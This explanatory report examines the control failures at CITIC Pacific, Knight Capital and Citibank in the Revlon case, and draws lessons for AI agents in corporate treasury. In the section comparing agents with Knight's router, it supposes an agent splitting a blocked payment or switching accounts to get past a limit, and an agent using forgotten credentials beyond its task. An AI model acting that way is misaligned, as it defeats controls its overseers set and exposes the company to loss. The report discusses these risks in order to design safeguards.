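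CITIC Pacific also had contracts to buy far more Australian dollars than the mine required. At the end of 2008, it kept contracts for up to A$2.9 billion to meet the mine's future needs. It had just transferred contracts for another A$5.3 billion to its parent, the state-owned CITIC Group, because they exceeded those needs. Before the transfer, the contracts could have required it to buy up to about 280% of what it expected to use, so most of the position wasn't a hedge.

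### Why a notional limit doesn't cap the loss

A simplified contract shows how a small notional amount can produce a large loss. Suppose a company agrees to buy Australian dollars every month for 24 months at a strike rate of US$0.87. It buys A$1 million in any month when the market rate is at or above the strike, and A$2 million when the rate is below it. The contract ends once the company has gained US$100,000 in total. The table assumes that the market rate stays constant.

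| Market rate | Monthly purchase | Monthly result | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$0.92 | A$1 million | US$50,000 gain | US$100,000 gain (the contract ends after two months) |
| US$0.87 | A$1 million | None | None |
| US$0.70 | A$2 million | US$340,000 loss | US$8.16 million loss |
| US$0.55 | A$2 million | US$640,000 loss | US$15.36 million loss |

A policy that allowed a notional amount of A$1 million a month would permit both this contract and an ordinary forward contract for A$1 million a month. At a market rate of US$0.70, the ordinary forward would lose US$4.08 million, half as much as this contract. If the company needs A$1 million a month for a mine, that smaller loss is mostly harmless, because the company still pays the 87 cents it planned for. The second A$1 million a month has no such purpose, so the loss on it leaves the company worse off.

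A company that buys a currency can't lose more than it pays, so CITIC Pacific's possible losses were not strictly "unlimited", as the SFC's lawyer described them. In the example, the most it could lose is US$41.8 million, if the Australian dollar became worthless. But that is twice the value of the notional amount at the strike and more than 400 times the maximum gain. A company that agrees to sell a currency it doesn't have does face unlimited losses, because the price could rise indefinitely.

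It would be better to limit the possible loss directly. The software could take the largest amount each contract might oblige the company to buy, assume the currency falls 30% below the strike, and add up the losses. In the example, the ordinary forward would lose US$6.3 million on this test and the target redemption forward US$12.5 million, so a limit of US$7 million would block only the target redemption forward. The result still depends on the size of the assumed fall, and a treasurer in early 2008 would have thought 30% cautious.

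### Authority, discovery and the final bill

CITIC Pacific's currency trades needed advance approval from the chairman, Larry Yung. In October 2008 Yung published a summary, quoted by Webb-site, of an investigation by the board's audit committee. According to the summary, the group finance director had not obtained this approval and had exceeded the limits of his authority, and the group financial controller had failed to act as a check and had not told the chairman about unusual trades. Both men resigned. Yung also said that the "potential maximum exposure under these contracts was not evaluated correctly", according to China Economic Review's *Citic Pacific faces potential $2bn forex losses on unauthorized trades*.

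Yung had an obvious interest in this account, since he would have shared the blame if he had approved the trades. If it is true, the banks accepted the contracts without his approval, so the rule existed only inside the company. The controller's job was the main safeguard left.

Outsiders had little chance of spotting the danger. Webb-site noted that CITIC Pacific's 2007 annual report mentioned "structured forward instruments" but gave no estimate of how a change in exchange rates would affect them.

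The finance director himself seems to have raised the alarm, after the market had turned. By August 2008, emails among executives showed growing concern about losses. On 6 September he wrote that the company might lose billions, according to testimony reported in the South China Morning Post's *Larry Yung's daughter 'hazy' on details of meeting*. He called an urgent meeting with the chairman and other executives the next day. On 8 September he asked a colleague to tell the executive committee that losses of about HK$377 million were building up, a tiny fraction of the possible loss. The colleague testified that she hadn't realised how serious the problem was "until it was too late".

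The company told investors about the losses on 20 October, six weeks after the urgent meeting. By then it had lost HK$0.8 billion on contracts it had closed or fulfilled and on related trades, and the contracts still open showed a loss of HK$14.7 billion. Its shares fell 55% when trading resumed the next day.

The SFC later accused the company and five former directors of misleading investors, because a company document dated 12 September said the directors knew of no material adverse change in its finances. A tribunal cleared them of market misconduct in 2017. *Transparency of information in the market* (Johnstone and Davis, 2017) criticised the tribunal's reasoning, but the SFC didn't appeal. The case concerned what the company told investors, so the ruling doesn't settle who authorised the trades.

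Estimates of the loss changed with the exchange rate. Business News' *Watchdog probes Citic Pacific board* reported that the company raised its estimate from HK$15.5 billion to HK$18.6 billion. The company's accounts for the year showed a loss of HK$15.9 billion, or HK$14.6 billion after tax. CITIC Pacific transferred some of the contracts to its parent and valued the loss on them at about HK$9.2 billion in its *Completion of the Connected Transactions* (2008). CITIC Pacific had to compensate the parent for taking the contracts, and the parent bought HK$11.6 billion of new shares, which raised its stake from 29% to 58%.

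CITIC Pacific then introduced many of the limits that a hedging policy normally contains. A new committee set limits for currencies and banks, and had to approve any new financial product, according to CITIC Pacific's *Summary Financial Report 2008*. Staff could hedge currencies only with ordinary forward contracts unless the committee agreed otherwise. In 2009 the committee raised the minimum credit rating it recommended for banks.

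These rules address the right problems, but the finance director had reportedly already broken a written rule. To make the new ones harder to break, the company could have told its banks to accept only ordinary forwards, and only with two signatures. Software could also have blocked other contracts, if staff could not trade outside it. It would have needed to count the maximum purchases under each contract, because counting only notional amounts might have produced a much lower hedge ratio.

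### J.P. Morgan's example of an agent proposing a hedge

In June 2026 J.P. Morgan published *Proof of Movement*, a paper on AI in corporate treasury that opens with an agent proposing a hedge. A supplier to a mid-sized manufacturer has changed the currency of its invoices, and the only sign is a small change in a payment file. If nobody acted, the change would create a $2.3 million mismatch over the quarter. Overnight, the agent notices it, updates the company's currency exposure and proposes a 90-day rolling hedge, which the company renews as it expires. The agent gets quotes from three banks and queues the trade for a person to approve. In the morning the treasurer sees a two-sentence summary, a confidence interval and a record of the agent's steps, and approves the trade in nine seconds.

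Treasury Today's *A glimpse into agentic treasury future* (2026) calls this a case study, but J.P. Morgan names no company and gives no results. The example shows how a bank thinks the work could be divided, but it is not evidence that an agent can do its part well.

The manufacturer's fixed-rule program compares a forecast with a band, whereas J.P. Morgan's agent in this example also decides that the forecast is wrong and changes it. If the agent has misread the file, or if a fraudster has altered it, the hedge creates a currency risk that the company didn't have. A 10% move in the exchange rate would then cost or earn the company about $230,000.

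J.P. Morgan explains that the treasurer could approve so quickly because the hedge was within limits the company had already set. But if those limits include a hedge ratio, the agent's revised forecast helps determine whether the trade complies, just as the duplicated file did in the manufacturer's case. The paper warns that systems acting on forecasts inherit the forecasts' errors, and that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. The treasurer could catch a false currency change by checking the supplier's contract or calling the supplier, but probably couldn't do either in nine seconds.

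## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

Software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent orders that nobody at the firm wanted, whereas people had chosen the contracts that cost CITIC Pacific HK$15.9 billion. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's order-routing system traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

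The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### A retired function and a reused flag

Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which sent orders to exchanges and other trading venues. A customer's order, called the parent order, is often too large to fill in one trade at a good price, so SMARS sent out smaller "child" orders until the shares traded added up to the parent order.

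To stop at the right point, the router needed a count of the shares already traded. Over nine years, Knight created a situation in which one server had no working count:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer stop itself, but nobody retested it.
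3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers. A technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

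When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated Power Peg.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100 shares each.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Router with a working counter | Power Peg without its counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Sends another order | Sends another order |
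| 10 | 1,000 | Stops | Sends another order |
| 11 | 1,100 | Already stopped | Sends another order |
| 18,900 | 1.89 million | Already stopped | Sends another order |

The last row is close to the actual average. Knight made over 4 million trades for 212 parent orders, or about 18,900 trades per order, and the average trade was for about 100 shares. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

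### Why the trades cost so much

By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had built up positions in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later.

A limit on Knight's net position would have applied to only $350 million of the $6.65 billion the firm had at risk, because a net position subtracts short sales from purchases. The purchases and short sales were in different companies, so Knight could not rely on a gain on one to cover a loss on the other.

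Knight's own orders also moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the day before. A firm that pushes a price up by buying has to sell the shares after it stops buying, probably for less.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction, the New York Times reported (Popper, 2012). In its quarterly results, it reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, including related costs (Knight Capital, 2012). Five days after the malfunction, the firm raised $400 million from investors to stay in business, and the following July it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

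Most of the trades were final. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six of the roughly 148 stocks then thought to be affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight wanted more cancellations, but the SEC held to rules it had adopted after the "flash crash" of May 2010, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012) by Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro argued that clear rules on cancellation gave the market certainty, in a statement that the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012).

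KfW could ask for its mistaken €6 billion back because the recipients had no claim to the overpaid money. But the traders who dealt with Knight had made valid trades at the market price, and many had presumably traded again since.

### The controls Knight had

Knight checked orders for errors in its customer interface, its order management system and its internal system for matching customers' orders, all of which came before the router. The 212 parent orders were legitimate and passed these checks. The fault then multiplied the orders at a point where Knight had few checks left.

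The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A separate set of orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered 97 of these emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they were weaker than a soft warning, which somebody at least has to dismiss. Even a careful reader might have missed the danger, because Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

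Knight also had a limit on the account that received Power Peg's surplus trades. This holding account, called the 33 Account, held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. It had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts purchases and short sales together, but Knight had not connected the limit to the entry of orders. The router kept trading until Knight's positions were more than 3,000 times that amount.

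If the positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. Growth may have been slower at first because only one of the eight servers was faulty, but even at an eighth of the average rate, the account would have reached the limit within ten seconds. A hard block at that point would have kept the loss very small, whatever had caused the surplus trades.

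A person watching the account was much less likely to stop the losses in time. Senior staff saw the large position on Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, when the market opened. PMON showed positions only after trades had happened, and it didn't display limits, so viewers had to remember them. It sent no automatic alerts, and on busy days its figures were late and inaccurate. The 33 Account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was producing the large position.

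The router lacked the most direct safeguard, a check that compared the orders entering it with those leaving it. In the example, this check would have blocked the eleventh child order because the first ten had already filled the parent. Such a check is a form of reconciliation, done before each order leaves instead of at the end of the day.

Knight did have a price limit, which stopped it from paying more than 9.5% above the market price at the time the parent order arrived. But the limit didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have caught surplus orders at normal prices. A size limit on each transaction would also have failed, because each trade was small. Only a cumulative limit or a comparison with the parent order could have caught the error.

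In one of Knight's trading groups, software automatically stopped trading in some strategies when profits or losses passed a set limit. Knight had not applied a similar automatic stop to the router.

### How removing the new code made matters worse

Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

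In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day and rolling back to the previous version is a standard response to a faulty update. But those seven servers still had the old Power Peg code, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, which now activated Power Peg on all eight servers.

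The old version had been safe only because no order carried the flag. When Knight rolled back the software, orders still carried the flag, a combination the firm had never run before. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the rollback or the share of the loss that followed it.

The same thing could happen in a treasury. Suppose the manufacturer installs a payment program in which code 7 on an invoice means "pay one instalment", while the previous program used code 7 for "pay in full". If the new program develops a fault and staff reinstall the old one without changing the invoices, the old program will pay every instalment invoice in full.

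Knight could have disconnected the whole router without knowing what caused the malfunction. Doing so would have left customers with unfilled orders, and the router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million.

The manufacturer could prepare for a program that starts paying suppliers twice with a procedure like this:

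1. Block new payments at the bank or at the payment hub, because the faulty program may ignore an instruction to stop.
2. Cancel any payments already waiting to go out.
3. Compare the bank's records with the approved invoices, and contact suppliers who have received too much.
4. Look for the fault on a copy of the program that cannot reach the bank.
5. Restart with one small payment and a low cumulative limit, then raise the limit in stages.

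Anyone on duty should be able to stop payments alone, since a mistaken stop makes some payments late. Restarting them should require two people because a mistake there could repeat the original loss.

Some markets now let brokers arrange in advance for their trading to be stopped. In March 2026, the New York Stock Exchange gave brokers on its trading floor wider powers to set pre-trade limits and "kill switch" actions, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026). A stop at the exchange doesn't depend on the broker's own faulty software.

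### What the Market Access Rule required

American brokers already had a legal duty to guard against this kind of accident. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, 21 months before Knight's malfunction, and most brokers with direct access to an exchange had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a program that malfunctions and repeats an order 1,000 times a second. If each order were for 300 shares at $20 and nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

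The SEC concluded that the financial checks had to run automatically before an order reached the market and had to count all orders sent, including those not yet filled. Suppose a broker with a $2 million limit has completed $1.5 million of trades and has another $1 million of orders waiting at exchanges. If it counts only completed trades, it appears to have $500,000 left, but it would exceed its limit by $500,000 if all the waiting orders were filled. Knight's limits for its trading groups had this weakness. Brokers whose orders often go unfilled may count them at less than full value, but they have to keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

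The table compares the main duties, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), with the SEC's findings.

| The rule's requirement | The SEC's finding at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit | No firm-wide limit could stop orders automatically |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | The router had no adequate check on the orders leaving it |
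| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was still incomplete in the summer of 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | The reviews didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The SEC accepted that the certificate's wording was an unintentional mistake, but Knight's weak reviews mattered more. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not reveal missing ones. In an SEC press release (2013), Daniel Hawke of the agency's enforcement division said brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

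The rule's text doesn't mention installing software or deleting old code. The SEC treated Knight's failures there as breaches of the general duty to manage the risks of market access. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, observed that some of these findings resembled requirements in another regulation the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. Knight could therefore have met every specific item in the table and still installed the code badly, but the first two items would probably have contained the damage.

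Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, and hired an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

### Limits across several systems

The SEC's explanation of the rule describes a simple way to enforce a firm-wide limit across systems that don't share a running total. A broker that wants to limit a customer to $1 million across five markets can set a limit of $200,000 in each. It may not raise the limit in one market when the customer has spent less in another, because the separate systems cannot confirm that in time.

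The manufacturer could do the same with its daily limit of €200,000. If it pays suppliers from accounts at four banks, it could set a limit of €50,000 at each. Each bank could then send one payment of €48,000 a day, but it would reject a second of that size even if the other three had sent nothing. This would reliably keep the total within €200,000, but it would also block some legitimate payments.

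The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) later stressed that brokers have to coordinate separate control systems. It also made clear that the rule covers an order whether a trader types it or a program generates it. If any electronic system helps carry out a trade, the pre-trade checks have to be automatic.

Brokers still get this wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that rely on separate systems without considering their combined effect, set limits too high to be useful, or have no proper procedure for raising a limit during the day and restoring it afterwards. FINRA recommends regularly testing whether hard blocks trigger. Knight would have failed such a test on the 33 Account, because a test order above $2 million would not have been blocked.

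### The earlier $7.5 million loss

Ten months before the router malfunctioned, Knight had a smaller accident that could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, it used made-up data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to generate the prices at which it offered to trade, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after completing a trade, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but according to the SEC, the firm did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders for a different reason.

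One of the repairs made the trading desk's system stop after a trade, so one bad price could no longer lead to a long series of bad trades. The router needed a similar safeguard. If Knight had asked which other systems could keep trading after an error, it might have noticed that the router had no independent check on when to stop. That is easier to see in hindsight, since the router had apparently worked correctly for years.

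### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

Knight's experience is most useful as evidence about the controls around a program, because those controls don't depend on the cause of an error. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays the €48,000 packaging invoice, but the bank's confirmation never arrives. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. The cause is different from Knight's misplaced counter, but the remedy is the same. The payment system should block any payment that would bring the total sent for an invoice above the approved amount.

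The case for removing unused access is even stronger with an agent. Power Peg did nothing for nine years because no order activated it. An agent with an old bank password or a forgotten payment tool doesn't need a particular flag to activate it, and may use it because it seems helpful for the task.

Rolling back an agent also presents some of the problems that Knight faced. If a company returns to an earlier language model but keeps the instructions, tools and permissions it set up for the newer one, it may create an untested combination. Rolling back also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent scheduled a payment for Friday and the company switches the agent off on Wednesday, the payment will still go out unless someone cancels it.

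The causes of failure are much less alike. Knight's fault was deterministic. A flagged order on the eighth server activated Power Peg every time, so engineers could reproduce the fault, trace it to the missing counter and delete the code. A simple retest in 2005 could have found it. Retesting an agent is less reliable, and a company can't correct a language model's judgement by deleting one function.

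Members of the US Congress raised this concern in a letter to the SEC in June 2026, after some brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues warned that generative AI output can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce or audit. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes for such agents. Those limits would be useful even if nobody could explain a particular trade.

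Agents may also respond to a block differently from Knight's software. If Knight had installed one, Power Peg would have kept sending orders and the block would have kept rejecting them. An agent that fails to make a €60,000 payment could try two payments of €30,000, or use another account. It might not intend to break the rules, and might treat the refusal as an ordinary obstacle to paying a bill. Knight's case doesn't show how an agent would respond, because Knight's software could not look for another route.

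The router also made about 1,500 trades a second, while a language model usually needs much longer to choose and carry out a single step. One agent making payments in turn could not match that pace, but it could if it wrote a program to make them or if the company ran many copies of it. Knight's losses came almost entirely from repetition, but in corporate treasury a single payment can be large enough to do serious harm.

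A language model might also have helped Knight. It could have read all 97 emails as they arrived, looked up Power Peg and flagged that a retired function was appearing in error messages. If the model had been allowed to pause the router but not to restart it or trade, a false alarm would have caused only a delay. But the model would have been a poor substitute for a working limit on the 33 Account, which would have required no judgement.

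In December 2026, FINRA advised brokers to keep AI agents away from trading and payment systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The regulator worried that agents could exceed their intended tasks and that their errors could compound. It also recommended detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A company that wants an agent to make payments can't follow the first recommendation, but it can decide in advance who may cut off the agent's access and make sure that person can do it without the agent's cooperation.

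## Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

Three people reviewed and approved Citibank's payment to the lenders of Revlon, an American cosmetics company, on 11 August 2020, whereas nobody had reviewed Knight's surplus orders before they reached the market. Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest. It also sent about $894 million of its own money, and it could not recover roughly $500 million of that for more than two years.

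The facts are unusually well established because Citibank sued. After a trial in December 2020, Judge Jesse Furman set out detailed findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). The Second Circuit overturned his conclusion in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), but took its account of the facts almost word for word from his ruling.

### Why Citibank entered a full repayment

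In 2016 Revlon took out a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. In August 2020 five of the lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were swapping their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon had to pay these five the interest owed so far, but it didn't have to repay their principal, the amount they had lent, because the new loan replaced it.

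Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made it awkward to pay only some of the lenders. For a similar swap in June, doing so would have required a "very manual process", according to evidence that Furman cited. Revlon therefore decided to pay interest to all the lenders, although the next regular payment wasn't due until 28 August. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to do this in Flexcube was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everyone in full.

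Staff then had to keep the principal from leaving the bank by directing it to a "wash account", an internal account that Citibank used for bookkeeping entries that moved no cash. Once the old loan had a zero balance, they could set it up again without the five lenders.

Suppose ten lenders have each lent $10 and two of them are swapping. Citibank enters a repayment of $100, directs it to the wash account and pays out $1 of interest. It then rebuilds the loan with eight lenders and a balance of $80. If the redirection fails, the bank sends out $101 instead of $1.

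The method required staff to record a repayment that nobody intended and then stop the money from going out. The manufacturer could run into the same problem when it merges two records for one supplier. A clerk might mark €900,000 of open invoices as paid under the old record and enter them again under the new one. If the payment program sends money for every invoice marked as paid unless the clerk turns that off, a clerk who forgets will send €900,000 by mistake. A function that can move invoices between records but can't send money would be much safer.

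### Three fields and an unsafe default

By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by wire transfer, because the vast majority of transfers went to outsiders. According to Citibank's manual, a user who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to override the default by setting three fields to an internal wash account.

| Field | Setting required by the manual | What the employee entered |
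|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |
| FRONT | Wash account | Nothing |
| FUND | Wash account | Nothing |

Park (2022), one of the appeals judges in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, called these fields "three cryptically named boxes". Someone who wanted to redirect principal would naturally choose the field called PRINCIPAL, and the screen seemed to confirm the choice. *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a screenshot in which the PRINCIPAL line pointed to an internal ledger account and the user had chosen to overwrite the default instruction.

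Flexcube sent money out by default, so forgetting a setting could release a payment by mistake. If it had held money by default, the same mistake would have made some payments late. At 5% a year, a one-day delay on $7.8 million costs about $1,100. But holding money by default would also add a step to every ordinary transfer, and staff who repeated that step hundreds of times a week might stop thinking about it.

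A hard block on unexpected repayments would have been less of a nuisance, and Citibank already had the information it needed for one. Revlon had sent only enough money for the interest and hadn't given the three business days' notice that the loan agreement required before an early repayment. A rule in Flexcube that released principal only after the borrower's money arrived would have stopped this payment, whatever the three fields contained.

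### Three reviewers with the same false belief

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval because three people had to review each transaction. A maker entered it, a checker verified it and an approver gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

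The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker agreed and forwarded it to the approver with a note that the principal was "set to Wash". The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three may have checked carefully, because the settings matched the rule they had in mind. Each request also stated that the principal was going to wash, which made the next reviewer less likely to start from the manual.

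When the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't state the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The checker expected $7.8 million to leave, so "yes" seemed the right answer. A warning that $901.7 million was about to go to 315 lenders would have been harder to accept, since that was more than 100 times the intended sum. The Flexcube warning gave too little information, whereas the trader in Citigroup's 2022 trading error faced 711 warnings at once.

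The maker and checker had another chance to notice the error at 6:53 that evening, when the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both the $7.8 million and the $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because they assumed Flexcube had "paid" the principal to the wash account. The label did not distinguish transfers within the bank from payments that had left it.

### What a third reviewer adds

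Suppose each of three reviewers misses 5% of faulty transactions. If they miss them independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If they share the same misunderstandings, so that the second and third miss whatever the first missed, the chance is 5%, which is 400 times as high.

| Reviewers | Faulty transactions that pass if misses are independent | Faulty transactions that pass if misses are shared |
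|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 5% |

Most teams fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small overlap in what reviewers misunderstand lets many more errors through. Suppose each of the three reviewers still misses 5% of faulty transactions, but 1% of faulty transactions involve something all three misunderstand, and their other misses are independent. About 1% of faulty transactions now get past all three, some 80 times as many as if all their misses were independent. The shared misunderstanding accounts for more than 99% of the errors that get through, so a fourth reviewer with the same training would hardly help.

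The 5% is only an illustration. The miss rate for the error Citibank's staff made was probably close to 100%, because anyone who believed that one field was enough would have approved the settings every time.

A company can't discover this problem from each reviewer's record, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors has the same 95% rate in both columns of the table. The treasurer could instead plant faulty payments in a test system and count how many all the reviewers miss.

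Giving reviewers different information is likely to help more than adding reviewers. At Citibank, someone who saw only that $7.8 million had come in from Revlon and that $901.7 million was about to go out could have caught the error without knowing what the FRONT field meant. For the same reason, several copies of one AI model would probably be poor at approving each other's work.

### The next morning

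At about 9 a.m. on 12 August, the checker who had verified the transaction the evening before began the daily reconciliation and quickly found very large discrepancies. The checker still believed that the settings were right, but the reconciliation exposed the error by showing where the money had gone.

The checker emailed the approver at 9:37 a.m. Both suspected a technical fault, and the approver warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". The approver learned only later in the day that the team had left two fields unset. Citibank began sending recall notices around 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after the checker's email. It didn't need to know the cause to ask for the money back, just as Knight didn't need to find its fault before disconnecting the router. But it had to work out what each of 315 lenders had received, which may explain some of the delay.

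In the meantime, four of the ten investment firms that later refused to return the money had learned that principal had arrived. At 2:06 p.m., about 20 minutes before Citibank sent the first notices asking for the money back, a bank acting for many of the lenders had sued Revlon and Citibank over an earlier deal that removed collateral backing the loan.

Lenders that had received about $385 million, or 43% of the principal, returned it. The ten firms, which managed money for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Investors doubted that Revlon could repay the loan, which was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A $500 million share was therefore worth only $100 million to $150 million on the market, so keeping the cash left the lenders at least $350 million better off. The lenders that returned the money had the same incentive, so the loan's low price can't fully explain why the others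 kept it.

In a submission supporting Citibank, the Loan Syndications and Trading Association told the appeals court that market participants routinely return incorrect payments, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Most of the creditors in the case belonged to the association.

### Whether the lenders could keep the money

Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake generally must return it, unless they have since relied on it in a way that would make repayment unjust. The ten firms invoked an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a real debt if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

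The reasoning behind the exception is that a creditor who accepts a payment gives up its claim against the debtor, and so has in a sense given something of value in exchange for the money. Courts also want people to be able to treat a wire transfer as final. In the leading case, from 1991, Banque Worms kept nearly $2 million that another bank had sent it on behalf of a borrower. The borrower had cancelled the instruction, but the loan was due and Banque Worms had already demanded repayment.

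In February 2021 Furman ruled for the lenders. He read the 1991 case to mean that only notice of a mistake they had when the money arrived would count, so even a recall notice an hour later would have been too late. He found that they had none. Each payment matched, to the penny, the principal and interest that Revlon owed. The statements Citibank sent with the payments described the interest as "due", which would have been true that day only if Revlon was repaying principal. No bank seemed to have made such a mistake before, and Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect one.

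Flexcube sent each lender the exact amount of its loan because Citibank's staff had entered a full repayment as a workaround. If someone had typed a wrong number instead, the payments would have looked much more like a mistake, and Citibank would probably have found it easier to get them back.

Judge Furman wrote that without the 1991 decision, it was "far from clear" that the lenders should keep the money, since Citibank had told them of its error within a day and there was no sign that they had relied on the payment in the meantime.

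The three appeals judges ruled for Citibank in September 2022. The majority gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. One was that Revlon's loan wasn't due for another three years, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. The other was that they had good reason to suspect a mistake:

- Citibank had given no advance notice of an early repayment, although the loan agreement required it.
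- The lenders believed that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the loan on the market for far less than its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had offered to exchange some of its other debt, in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

The majority concluded that a careful investor who stood to lose from a mistake would have called Citibank, and that the call would have revealed the error. None of the ten firms contacted Citibank or Revlon. The majority acknowledged that the lenders had no incentive to check, since they could only lose money by asking. A company therefore can't count on the recipient to point out a mistaken payment. Park agreed with the result but thought the case was simpler. In his view, the lenders weren't yet entitled to be repaid, and that was enough to decide it.

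The table applies the majority's reasoning to a smaller case. Suppose the manufacturer's bank pays $48,000 to a supplier in New York by mistake.

| Situation | Could the bank recover the money? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's invoice is due, and the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake | Probably not |
| The invoice is due, but the manufacturer has just told the supplier that it can't pay this month | Probably, if a careful supplier would have asked about the payment |
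| The invoice isn't due for three months | Probably |
| The manufacturer owes the supplier nothing | Yes, unless the supplier has relied on the money in a way that would make repayment unjust |

### What the litigation says about reversing payments

Citibank had settled with all ten firms by 16 December 2022, 28 months after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. For nearly 19 of those months, the most recent ruling let the lenders keep everything. Two courts reached opposite conclusions from the same facts, so Citibank could hardly have predicted the result on the day it discovered the error.

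Some of the delay had little to do with Citibank. The appeals court heard the case in September 2021 and took almost a year to decide it. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted responsibility for the time it took. He explained that the majority had first drafted an opinion referring the question to New York's highest court, then changed its mind, mainly because a referral would usually have added at least another year.

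The delay was expensive even though Citibank won. At an interest rate of 2%, going without $500 million costs $10 million a year, before any legal fees. When Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, it was not yet settled whether the ten firms' clients had been repaid or were still Revlon's creditors.
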